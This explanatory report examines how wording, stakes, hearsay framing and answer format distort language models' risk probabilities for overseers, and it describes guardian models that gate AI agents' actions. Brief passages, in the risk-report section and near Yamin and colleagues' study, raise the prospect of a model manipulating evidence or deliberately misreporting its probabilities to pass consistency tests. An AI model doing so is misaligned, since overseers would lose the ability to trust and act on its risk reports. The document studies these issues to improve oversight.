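# How context changes the risk estimates that AI systems give their overseers

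## Risk estimates from AI systems and when context should change them

An AI risk estimate is a probability or risk score that an AI model gives to an overseer, the person or group who has to decide what to do about a possible harm. The overseer might be an engineering team choosing whether to release a software update, or a security group watching what an AI agent does on company machines. Often the estimate is a probability that the model writes when the overseer asks how likely an event is. Some systems instead compute a score from the model's output.

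A good risk estimate depends on the evidence about the case and on how often similar cases have gone wrong. But the probability an AI system states can also change when someone rephrases the question, mentions how much an accident would cost, or asks for a frequency instead of a percentage. An overseer who sees only the final number cannot tell what changed it.

### Who asks for a risk estimate

People usually ask a model to estimate risk because they have too many cases to assess themselves. Liu, Jabre and colleagues report in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) that engineers at Meta submit tens of thousands of code changes a day, and that about two in a thousand cause an outage. Meta used to freeze all changes during busy periods such as the holidays, which lowered the risk but delayed everyone's work. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes a more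 selective method, in which a model scores each change by how likely it is to cause a severe fault, and a gate stops the highest-scoring ones. Gating the riskiest 10% of changes caught 27.9% of severe faults with an older statistical model, and about one and a half times as many with a fine-tuned language model. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, the language model outputs 0 or 1, and the system converts the likelihoods of those two outputs into a score between 0 and 1. Teams can set the cut-off according to how much risk they will tolerate.

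AI agents that act on a computer need the same kind of check at each step. When OpenAI's coding agent Codex plans an action outside its sandbox, the restricted area it runs in, it sends the plan to a second agent, which can approve low-risk actions on its own. This is meant to interrupt users less often, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. The second agent gives a rationale when it rejects an action, and OpenAI reports that in internal use Codex then found an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. In *CORA* (2026), a "guardian" model gives each action a phone agent proposes a score from 0 to 1, and the action runs only if the score is at or below a threshold.

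A gate that stops the riskiest 10% of changes needs only the order of the scores to be right. If a new prompt raised every score but kept the order the same, the gate would stop the same changes. But anyone who asks a model for a probability and compares it with a fixed cut-off needs the number itself to be right.

AI developers also publish risk reports, in which a company's staff judge its models in general. An AI risk estimate, by contrast, comes from a model and usually concerns one case. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic issues a Risk Report on its own models every three to six months. Internal experts draft it, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, and outside reviewers comment in some cases. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic set out to evaluate how far its systems pose catastrophic risk. The August 2026 edition runs to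 186 pages. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post, reconstructs part of its argument, a long chain of claims that leads to ratings such as "low" and "somewhat low". The distinction between risk reports and AI risk estimates may become less clear. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates a stage at which AI systems do much of the research and analysis behind risk assessment, and it asks for very high evidentiary standards then, because the same systems might be able to manipulate the evidence.

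### Evidence, base rates and log-odds

Suppose a company has an update ready for an AI agent that manages customers' files. An overseer asks a model for the chance that releasing the update as it stands will cause data loss within 30 days. The model's estimate is 3% with one wording of the question and 8% with another, even though both wordings specify the same event and period and include the same evidence.

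To say what is wrong with that, one needs an account of what would have made the change right. Estimation starts from the base rate, which is how often the event has happened in comparable past cases. If 3 of the last 100 comparable updates lost data, a forecaster who knows nothing else should begin at 3%. Evidence then moves the estimate, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not: multiply the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the event is coming, divided by how probable it is if the event is not. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

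new log-odds = old log-odds + log likelihood ratio

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 3% has log-odds of −3.48.

Suppose the overseer now learns that the update rewrites the routine that deletes files. In the company's records, 60% of the updates that lost data had rewritten that routine, compared with 20% of the updates that caused no loss. The likelihood ratio is 3 and its logarithm is 1.10, so the new log-odds are −3.48 + 1.10 = −2.38, a probability of about 8.5%. The estimate has nearly tripled, and the increase is justified.

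The second wording had almost the same effect, although it added no evidence. It moved the estimate from 3% to 8%, which raised the log-odds by 1.03 to −2.44. A fact would justify that shift if it had a likelihood ratio of 2.8, meaning it was 2.8 times as common among updates that lose data as among updates that do not.

Percentage points don't show how much evidence a change in an estimate requires. Moving from 3% to 8% and moving from 50% to 55% are both changes of five points, but the first is a log-odds shift of 1.03 and the second is a shift of only 0.20, which far weaker evidence would justify. At Meta's base rate of 0.2%, a shift of 1.03 would raise the estimate to about 0.56%. That is an increase of less than half a percentage point, but it would nearly triple the number of outages an overseer expects.

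### The residual context effect

A context effect is any change in a stated probability that comes from how, where or about what someone asks the question. Some context effects are justified, since a longer prompt may contain a relevant fact. The part that matters for oversight is what remains after subtracting the justified part. To measure it, the overseer fixes one version of the question as the reference wording and computes:

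residual context effect = (log-odds in the new context − log-odds under the reference wording) − the log-odds shift that evidence in the new context justifies

"Residual context effect" is this report's descriptive label, not an established term. When two wordings are equivalent, the justified shift is zero, so the whole 1.03 in the example is residual.

In other cases, the justified shift has to be subtracted from the observed shift to get the residual. If the second prompt had also mentioned a fact with a likelihood ratio of 2, the justified shift would have been 0.69 and the right answer about 5.8%, so an answer of 8% would have left a residual of 0.34. If the model had answered 4% to that prompt, the residual would have been −0.40, because the estimate moved less than the evidence warranted. Context can also change the base rate. The base rate for updates to a storage service comes from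 a different set of past cases than the base rate for updates in general. The difference between the two is also part of the justified shift, provided the overseer does not count the same information again as evidence.

Random variation also has to be removed. Many models give different answers when the same prompt is run twice, so a single pair of answers is not enough to separate this variation from an effect of wording. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) therefore asks for each probability five times and averages the answers.

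The formula is often hard to apply because overseers rarely know the likelihood ratio of a fact in a prompt. Equivalent wordings avoid this problem because they add no facts, so the estimate should stay the same. The wordings must describe the same event, however. "The update causes data loss" and "a customer permanently loses a file" are different events, so a model can correctly give them different probabilities. Between two people, phrasing can also be evidence, since a person who asks "how likely is this to fail?" may have grounds for suspicion, and a listener can reasonably take that into account. But an overseer who wrote both versions from the same file knows that the choice of words reflects no extra knowledge, so an estimate that changes with the wording does not help them.

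Psychologists found effects of this kind in people long before language models existed. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe program was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When it was described as one under which 400 would die, 22% did. Both versions stated the probabilities, so the wording changed people's choices rather than their probability estimates. *Context effects on probability estimation* (2020) found that context also changes the estimates. People's estimates of an event's probability were biased away from the probabilities of other events in the same context, and the bias appeared to grow with uncertainty, which is largest at intermediate probabilities. Language models also show framing effects, though the size of the effects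 varies considerably between models.

### Stakes belong in the threshold

Suppose the overseer's prompt adds that the files are irreplaceable. That is a reason for more caution, because losing them would be worse. But in decision theory the severity of a loss is separate from its probability, so the probability estimate should not rise for that reason alone.

Call the cost of intervening needlessly c_FP (a false positive) and the cost of failing to intervene when harm is coming c_FN (a false negative). If the probability of harm is p, intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP and not intervening has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Intervention is the cheaper course when

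(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

and solving for p gives the decision threshold, the probability above which the overseer should step in:

p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

In the running example, a needless hold is a loss of 10 and a missed incident a loss of 190, in whatever unit the company uses, so p* is 10/(10 + 190), or 5%. The estimates from the two wordings fall on either side of p*.

| Probability of data loss | Expected cost of holding | Expected cost of releasing | Cheaper course |
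|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9.7 | 5.7 | Release |
| 5% | 9.5 | 9.5 | Either |
| 8% | 9.2 | 15.2 | Hold |

Whether the update ships now or later depends on which of two equivalent questions someone happened to ask the AI system. It is unclear what an overseer who discovers this should do, since neither estimate is obviously right.

The 190 in the formula is how much worse it is to miss the incident than to hold the update. If holding incurs a loss of 10 whether or not the update is faulty, and the data loss itself counts as 200, the difference is 190. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* builds its test problems on the same basis, starting with a threshold and a fixed loss from intervening, then calculating how large the averted loss must be. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use the same arithmetic to write equivalent instructions. Anyone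 who minimizes expected loss would take the same action whether told to act above a 5% probability, told that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins 19 points or loses one.

If the loss from a missed incident rises to 390, p* falls to 2.5%, and an update with a 3% risk should wait even though its risk hasn't changed. An update with a true risk of 2% should still go ahead. But if mentioning the larger loss also raises the model's estimate to 4%, the overseer will hold that update because the loss has been counted twice, once in the threshold and again in the estimate. Under the principle that decision theorists call prize independence, a rational agent's probability for an event stays the same when the rewards attached to it change. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, trace this principle to the founders of subjective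 probability theory, and researchers have begun to test whether models follow it.

An exception is that the stakes sometimes carry information about how likely a loss is. Irreplaceable files may sit in an old system that breaks easily, or in one that engineers test with unusual care. The probability should then change by the likelihood ratio of that fact about the system. It is better for the overseer to state the fact in the prompt than to leave the model to guess it from the size of the loss.

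When a model returns only a verdict, it is harder to separate how likely damage is from how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex also weighs what the user wanted, and OpenAI says the reviewer approves nominally risky actions that the user explicitly requested. A user's permission mainly affects how much risk is acceptable and has much less effect on how likely damage is. An overseer who sees only an approval can't tell which of the two changed, but could if the model reported a probability separately from its decision.

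### Whether the number has to be a belief

The term "probability estimate" suggests that a language model has a degree of confidence and reports it, but some philosophers would object that it may not have one. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider it plausible that models have credences, or degrees of belief, but find the evidence inconclusive. They also worry that even if models have credences, the techniques for measuring them may not track them. Researchers ask the model for a number, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or read off the probability the model assigns to the word "True". Nothing guarantees that these three methods agree, or that any of them measures a belief.

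An overseer acts on a risk estimate whether or not it expresses a real belief. If a release requires an estimated risk below 5%, an estimate of 3% allows it and an estimate of 8% blocks it. The overseer needs events given a 5% probability to happen about 5% of the time, and needs the estimate to stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Both can be tested from the system's outputs without settling what a belief is. Keeling and Street describe this practical attitude but reject it as an account of what most scientists mean, because those scientists say they want models that are honest about their own confidence, and a model could be well calibrated merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. That is a fair point about honesty, but a good imitation is enough for an overseer deciding on a release.

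The objection keeps some force where the overseer wants the number to predict what the model itself will do. Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They tried to predict the answers from a single inferred degree of belief. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. For weak models it had much less. They conclude only that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting capable models, whatever the answer to the philosophical question.

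Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model's stated probability leaves out information that its decisions reveal. On four medical diagnosis tasks, they asked models for a probability and, in a separate conversation, for a decision. If the probability contained all the relevant information the model had, also knowing the decision should not improve a prediction of the patient's true condition. Their statistical test found that it did in all 16 pairings of model and task. The improvement was usually small for stronger models. Knowing the decision cut prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15% for the smaller Llama-4 Scout. An overseer who reads only the probability may therefore miss information that the same model's decision would have revealed. Yamin and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass their tests while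 deliberately misreporting.

People who act on the number may also assume it is better founded than it is. Valentine (2026) observes in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that when an expert gives a probability, most people assume a well-understood procedure produced it, as with rain forecasts or surgery odds. A client whose financial adviser put the chance of ruin at 0.05%, and later admitted to guessing, would feel misled even if the guess was sincere. Valentine is writing about human researchers, but readers could make the same assumption about a model's "3%", and they cannot see the wording that would have produced 8%.

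## Wording the event

Before a model estimates a risk, the overseer has to put the event into words. For the file-management update, the overseer can ask about data loss or about a safe release, name one broad event or list the ways it could happen, and state a colleague's remark as fact or attribute it to the colleague. These choices don't change the update itself. Researchers have tested several of them on language models, though usually with questions about medical treatment, investments or everyday scenes rather than software releases.

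### Success or failure

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) introduces FrameBench-HPS, a benchmark that describes the same chance either as success or as failure. It has 240 scenarios, 60 each on healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. In one, the user is thinking of putting $8,000 of $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. One version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, another gives a 40% chance that it will not, and a neutral version puts the probability of a positive outcome at 60%. Each scenario appears in all three versions at success chances of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, for a total of 2,880 prompts. Two people checked every scenario to make sure that the paired versions described the same decision.

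The prompt gave the models the chance of success, so they never had to estimate it. They returned a recommendation (yes, no or uncertain), a risk score from 1 to 5 and some other ratings. The benchmark therefore measures how a model responds to a given probability. An overseer faces the same situation whenever a prompt contains a base rate or another system's estimate.

Across seven models, switching between success and failure wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of 6,644 complete comparisons. The recommendation reversed between yes and no in only 0.6% of comparisons, and every other change was into or out of "uncertain". It was uncertain under success wording and no under failure wording in 1,301 comparisons, and it changed from yes to uncertain in 681. A test that counted only reversals would have missed almost all of these changes. The difference between uncertain and no matters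 in a release process, where an uncertain answer might send the update to an engineer for review while a no stops it.

Failure wording also raised the risk score in every model, by 0.285 points on average. The shift shrank steadily as success became more likely, from 0.535 points at a 20% chance of success to 0.109 at 80%. Release decisions usually concern unlikely harms, and the update in the running example has roughly a 97% chance of going well, which is outside the range that Zhang and colleagues tested. Extrapolating the trend suggests a small shift there, but a whole-number score from 1 to 5 is too coarse to show a 3% risk turning into an 8% one.

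Variation between repeated runs explains little of the effect. For three of the models, the researchers rewrote 32 scenarios in conversational language and ran each prompt three times. Repeats of the same prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, while success and failure versions disagreed 34.3% of the time. Of the seven models, GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation most often, in 63.3% of comparisons, and the other six ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL to 33.4% for GPT-5. All seven have newer successors, but GPT-5 did worse than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini, so newer models won't necessarily do better.

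The researchers' most effective remedy was to replace the probability statement in either version of the user's prompt with one sentence giving both the chance of a positive outcome and the chance of no positive outcome. The share of recommendations that changed with the wording fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, and the average difference in risk score fell from 0.363 to about zero. Telling the model to work out both probabilities and disregard the phrasing helped less, and 22.8% of recommendations still changed.

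That improvement is partly built in, because the prompts are identical once both versions contain the same sentence. The remaining 6.7% is about what repeated runs of the same prompt produce anyway. The rewrite removes the difference in wording before the model sees it, so the model remains as sensitive to wording as it was. This is good enough for an overseer whose software assembles the prompts. But it works only when the prompt includes a probability that can be subtracted from 100%, and a colleague who writes that the migration "should be fine" hasn't given one. Consistent advice can also be wrong, and most of the scenarios had no correct answer to compare it with.

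Wording can change the probabilities a model returns without changing its recommendation. Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, picks from a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev an edited framing problem, a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble of equal expected value. Jev chose the certain outcome in all 1,000 responses, whether the prompt described gains or losses. But loss wording lowered the probability it returned for the gamble, by 7 points when the gamble was listed first and by 14 points when the certain outcome was.

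On the original version of the problem, from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 study, loss wording raised the gamble's probability by 32 to 36 points, although Jev still chose the certain option in 97% of responses. Its confidence scores imply that the probability rose from about 5% to about 40%, a log-odds shift of roughly 2.5. In the edited problem the shift was between 0.4 and 0.7 in the opposite direction, so an overseer couldn't correct for loss wording by subtracting a fixed amount. These probabilities concern which answer to pick rather than how likely an event is, but software that acts only above a confidence cut-off would still behave differently, because on the original problem Jev's confidence dropped from about 90% to between 16% and 25%.

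### Affirmative or negated

The failure versions in FrameBench-HPS describe a worse result and also contain the word "not". Zhang and colleagues did not include a version such as "a 40% chance of failure", so their results can't show how much of the effect comes from the negation.

An overseer can ask for the probability that the update will lose data or the probability that it won't, and the two answers should add up to 100%. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked GPT-5 for Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's chances of winning each of several US states in 2020, and the two candidates' chances added up to very nearly 100%. But neither question asked about a candidate not winning. The model could also see its seven most recent answers, so it may have subtracted one number from 100.

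Describing an event by negation can also leave the alternatives vague. *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* describes a 1997 experiment in which Rottenstreich and Tversky told people about a criminal trial. One group judged the probability that the trial would not result in a guilty verdict, and another judged the probability of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury". The second group's median estimate was higher, although both descriptions covered the same outcomes.

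When a risk question names only the good outcome, the alternatives may include more than the harm in question. The opposite of "the update succeeds" includes slow performance and a cancelled release as well as data loss, so subtracting the probability of success from 100% does not give the probability of data loss. It is safer to state the harm directly, as in "the update causes data loss", and to negate that exact sentence if the opposite is needed.

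### Evidence stated as fact or as hearsay

A prompt can present the same evidence as established or as something a person said. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models an everyday scene and a statement about it, and asked how likely the statement was. In a separate call, the model received the same item with one new sentence, which the data set labelled as making the statement more or less likely. For example, if the scene is wet ground and umbrellas and the statement is that it has rained, news of a water-splashing festival nearby should lower the probability. Jhang introduced the new sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

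Jhang ran the test on 15 configurations of models and settings, with 120 or 240 scenes each. When the prompt presented the new sentence as fact, estimates in every configuration moved in the labelled direction on average. In 13 configurations, they moved reliably less when the prompt presented the sentence as hearsay, by a difference of 2.0 to 8.9 points. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, where the difference was only 0.9 points, and a small Qwen model, where hearsay moved the estimates slightly more than fact did.

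A smaller update for hearsay is reasonable, and Bayes' rule indicates how much smaller it should be. Call the reported fact U. Suppose that a speaker asserts U with probability a when it is true and with probability b when it is false, whether or not harm is coming. The report then has the likelihood ratio

[a × P(U | harm) + b × P(not U | harm)] / [a × P(U | no harm) + b × P(not U | no harm)]

In the running example, U is the claim that the update rewrites the deletion routine, which was true of 60% of the updates that lost data and 20% of those that did not. If a speaker asserts U 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio for the assertion is 0.58/0.26, or about 2.2, compared with 3 for U itself. Hearing the assertion should therefore raise the estimate from 3% to about 6.5%, while learning that U is true should raise it to about 8.5%. If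 the speaker is equally likely to assert U whether or not it is true, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 3%. The estimate should fall below 3% only if the speaker is more likely to assert U when it is false, and the words "someone said" give no reason to think so.

Hearsay is therefore a poor reason for an estimate to move the wrong way, but it made such reversals more common. They rose from 14.6% to 17.3% of updates for Qwen3-8B, from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo-2-7B and from 9.2% to 11.7% for OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol. Some labels are debatable (Jhang disagreed with 3 of 20 in a spot check), but a wrong label would affect both wordings.

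Jhang concludes that reporting changes the direction of the movement as well as its size. Part of the increase in reversals may have a simpler explanation. If hearsay shrinks the real movement toward zero, the same random variation between runs will make more estimates move in the wrong direction. An overseer could distinguish the two explanations by running each prompt several times and averaging the estimates, which should remove most of the reversals caused by random variation.

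The overall averages also don't show that evidence for a statement has a different effect from evidence against it. The table gives the average change in probability, in percentage points.

| Model | For, as fact | For, as hearsay | Against, as fact | Against, as hearsay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | +25.9 | +23.3 | −24.7 | −16.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | +27.9 | +24.9 | −28.7 | −23.5 |
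| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +25.4 | +24.0 | −18.6 | −13.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +17.8 | +16.1 | −17.3 | −17.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +14.4 | +4.7 | −25.6 | −25.7 |

The top three models discounted hearsay more heavily when it counted against the statement, while OLMo-2 discounted it only when it counted in favour. Jhang noticed this after seeing the results and did not test it formally. If the top three models treat risk questions the same way, they would discount a colleague's reassurance more than a colleague's warning when asked whether data will be lost, and less when asked whether a release is safe.

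Jhang makes no claim about how large the discount should be, because the data set records only the direction of each update. The overseer can at least name the source. The model can judge reliability much better from "the change log shows" or "an engineer who has not read the code said" than from "someone said". Rewriting a remark as a fact to tidy the prompt can make the model update too much.

### One broad event or a list of its parts

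"The update causes data loss" covers many possible failures, such as a faulty deletion routine, an interrupted migration or an overwritten backup. Listing these failures adds no evidence if the event already included them all, but it often changes people's risk estimates.

Some of the earliest evidence comes from fault trees, diagrams that sort the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed experienced mechanics a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked them to divide 100 imagined cases among its seven main branches. Another group saw a tree with three branches missing. *Fault Trees* reports that people were largely insensitive to what the researchers had left out, and that they judged a branch more important when the tree showed it as two branches. Adding detail to the tree had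 only small effects.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general explanation, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description A has a degree of support, s(A), which stands for how strong the evidence for it seems. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give the judged probability of A rather than its alternative B as

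P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A is a broad description that covers A₁ and A₂, the theory assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the parts of an event can raise its support by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked or making them more prominent. Judging each part separately can raise it further. Suppose "the update causes data loss" has a support of 3 and "it does not" has 97, so the judged probability is 3%. If a list of failures raises the first figure to 6, the probability becomes 6/103, or 5.8%, which is above the 5% threshold in the running example even though the evidence is the same. Listing the ways the update could go right would lower the probability.

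In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) found that doctors gave a set of diagnoses a higher total probability when more of them were named. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians. Half of the physicians gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. "None of the above" received 50% on the short list, but on the long list it and the three added diagnoses totalled 69%. The average for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. Naming more diagnoses also affected decisions. When medical students read about a woman with a fever and headache, 20% recommended a brain scan if the text named only sinusitis as a possible cause, and 32% did if it also named four more serious conditions.

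The higher number may be the more accurate one, since a longer list may remind a doctor of an illness worth considering. In another experiment, though, Redelmeier and colleagues could compare the estimates with published frequencies. Each of 52 expert physicians judged one of four possible outcomes for a heart attack patient, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The average probabilities added up to 164%, and every group overestimated the outcome it judged. When medical students judged only either survival or death in hospital, the averages were 78% and 21%. This total of 99% suggests that people underweight possibilities nobody has named, rather than simply inflating whatever outcome they are asked about.

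*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) instead attributes such patterns to random error. If error pulls every estimate toward 50%, several small probabilities will all come out too high and their sum will exceed 100%. Estimates for an event and its complement will still add up to 100%, because one rises by as much as the other falls. Both accounts imply that an overseer who asks about each failure separately and adds the answers will tend to get too large a total.

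Listing an event's parts does not always raise its estimated probability. Edward Wisniewski and colleagues found no increase in their experiments, and a decrease when the description named an unrepresentative instance. Redden and Frederick found in six studies that detail could make an event seem less likely, especially if people already had those details in mind (*Unpacking Unpacking*, 2011). They argue that a longer description is harder to process and that people take the difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. An overseer therefore can't assume that listing failures will make a risk estimate more cautious.

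Few experiments have tested unpacking directly on language models, and the closest ones examine related questions. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that the models of the time often broke the rules of probability in the same systematic ways as people. Imannezhad and colleagues asked GPT-5 about combinations such as "Trump wins Nevada or Biden wins Georgia". An "or" statement is at least as likely as either of its parts, but GPT-5 gave it a lower probability than one of them in 18.7% of cases, compared with 57.5% for people. So mentioning a second way for harm to happen can lower the estimate, the opposite of what the physicians did.

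Models can also wrongly judge an event more likely when an added detail narrows it. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. Jev correctly chose the occupation alone in all 500 responses to the well-known version of the problem, but in none of the 500 responses to an edited version. Across 30 such tasks, it made the error in 54% of 15,000 responses. "The update loses data because of the new deletion routine" is also narrower than "the update loses data", so it can't be more probable, but the added cause may make it sound more plausible.

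Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail rather than weigh one specific diagnosis against unspecified alternatives. The simplest way to follow that advice in a release question is to describe the harm and its absence equally briefly. If a list is needed to clarify what counts, the overseer should use the same one for every update, so that different lists don't produce different estimates.

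### Defining the event

"Data loss" can refer to many different events. Engineers who draw fault trees have to define the failure at the top of the tree before they look for causes, and a text on fault trees from TU Delft lists three kinds of boundary for that definition: external, internal and temporal. For the update, an external boundary might include files on the company's servers and exclude copies on customers' laptops. An internal boundary could define how much damage counts, for instance whether a file is lost if engineers restore it from backup an hour later. The temporal boundary is the 30-day period, which needs a starting point.

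A probability question should specify what the company will do in the meantime, since the chance of loss "if we release the update as it stands" differs from the chance when engineers may still fix it first. It should also name the record that will be used to decide whether the event happened, or nobody will be able to score the estimate later. Its definition of the event must match the one used for the base rate. If the 3 losses in the last 100 updates were all permanent, a question that also counts temporary losses needs a different and probably higher starting point.

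A hurried overseer might write:

> Someone on the storage team said the update touches the deletion code. It could wipe files, corrupt them or break syncing. How likely is it to go wrong?

A more careful version would be:

> Suppose the company releases the update as it stands. The event is that, within 30 days of release, the incident log records at least one customer file on the company's servers that the update made permanently unrecoverable. Of the last 100 comparable updates, 3 had such an event. The change log shows that this update rewrites the routine that deletes files. In the company's records, 60% of the updates with the event rewrote that routine, as did 20% of the updates without the event. What is the probability of this event?

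The revised prompt drops the phrase "go wrong" because it would cover a slow release as well as a lost file. It also drops the list of failures, which mixed kinds of data loss with a syncing fault that might lose nothing. It gives the base rate in both forms, a remedy that Zhang and colleagues tested, though only on advice and for chances between 20% and 80%. It now cites the change log as the source for the deletion routine. If the colleague's remark were the only source, the prompt should state this and describe what the colleague had seen. With the log as the source, Bayes' rule gives about 8.5% from the figures in the prompt, and the overseer can compare the model's answer with that.

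## Choosing the form of the answer

The revised question about the file-management update asks for a probability. The overseer could also ask for several estimates, a range, a risk score from 1 to 5 or a phrase such as "unlikely". They could also have the model write out its reasoning first. With a decision threshold of 5%, the form has to be precise enough to distinguish a 3% risk from an 8% one, and the answer should still change when the evidence does.

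### A single number

Models use very little of a scale from 0 to 100. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer test questions and rate their confidence in each answer with a whole number. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 in 68% of cases, but only 79% of those answers were right.

Similar rounding at the bottom of the scale would be a serious problem for an overseer. Rounding 3% up to 5% raises the log-odds by 0.53, half the effect of the wording change in the running example, and puts the estimate exactly on the threshold. Rounding 3% down to 0% makes the loss look impossible.

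A coarser scale can make confidence ratings more informative. Dai and Wang measured how well ratings separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In all seven models they tested this way, a scale from 0 to 20 did better than one from 0 to 100. On a risk question, though, each step on the 0 to 20 scale covers five percentage points, so a 3% risk has to be reported as 0% or 5%.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) found that four models gave less accurate probabilities on smaller scales. The test problems had exact answers under Bayes' rule. Replacing the 0–100 scale with 0–13 or 0–15 raised the average error by 6.8 points when the problem stated percentages, and by 8.2 to 11.5 points when it stated frequencies. With percentages on the full scale, 31% of responses repeated a figure from the problem. The smaller scales cut that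 share to under 2% but still increased the error.

These results are compatible because Dai and Wang's measure depends on whether right answers get higher ratings than wrong ones, while Jhang's depends on the distance from the correct number. For a rare harm, it is safer to ask for a percentage and allow decimals.

### Written reasoning before the number

Jhang also compared four forms of answer, using models that reasoned only when prompted to. Some problems required Bayes' rule. Others required calculating the overall chance of success from the success rates of two groups, or from the equivalent failure rates. The table shows average errors in percentage points and the gap between answers to the success and failure versions.

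| Form of answer | Error, Bayes' rule | Error, two groups | Gap between success and failure versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Written arithmetic, then one number | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Writing out the arithmetic removed nearly all of the error. The average error was below one point, so there can have been little rounding. The revised question about the update is the same kind of problem, so asking for a short calculation should help there.

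A rigid template is riskier. In an exploratory test, Jhang had models fill in a template with a starting estimate, an adjustment for the evidence and a final estimate. On Bayes' rule problems, this lowered the average error of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model from 24.1 to 16.7 points but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 15.7 to 25.4.

Many risk questions involve no such calculation, and reasoning seems to help less with them. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that reasoning gave a forecasting model a real but small gain in accuracy, and that the model's confidence did not depend on the reasoning.

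The evidence on extreme answers is mixed. In the hearsay study, Jhang found that reasoning made two OpenAI models better at telling evidence for a statement from evidence against it. It also reduced the weight they put on probabilities near 0% or 100%, from 13% and 18% to 9% and 11%. But according to Jhang's summary of *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), eight reasoning models leaned toward the two ends of the scale whether their reasoning budget was high or low. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) warn that long reasoning can make models overconfident. But they compared reasoning lengths in only one small model, on 47 trick questions, and its calibration error fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning.

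### Several weighted estimates

An overseer can ask for five estimates, each with a weight for how likely the model thinks that estimate is, and combine them into a weighted mean. In one answer that Jhang recorded, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol had read about Tomasz, a keen hiker who lists every bird he sees. It had to judge how likely it was that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. When the prompt asked for one number, the model gave 2%. In a separate call it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted mean is

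0.15 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 5 = 1.925%

With equal weights it would be 2.3%. Either mean can fall between round numbers even when most of the estimates are round.

The idea comes partly from research on people, which found that the average of a person's two guesses tends to be more accurate than one guess. But a model writes its five estimates in a single response, where each can depend on the ones before it, so averaging them is not like averaging estimates from separate runs.

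Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one number makes answers less extreme. In the hearsay study, Jhang counted answers of at most 5% or at least 95%, and this format reduced their share in all 15 configurations, by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points. It also often weakened the models' response to evidence. When the models gave one number, new facts moved it in the right direction by 16.1 to 28.9 points on average. Asking for five estimates changed that movement by between -13.7 and +0.5 points. Using the estimate with the largest weight instead of the mean preserved more of the movement in 14 of the 15 configurations.

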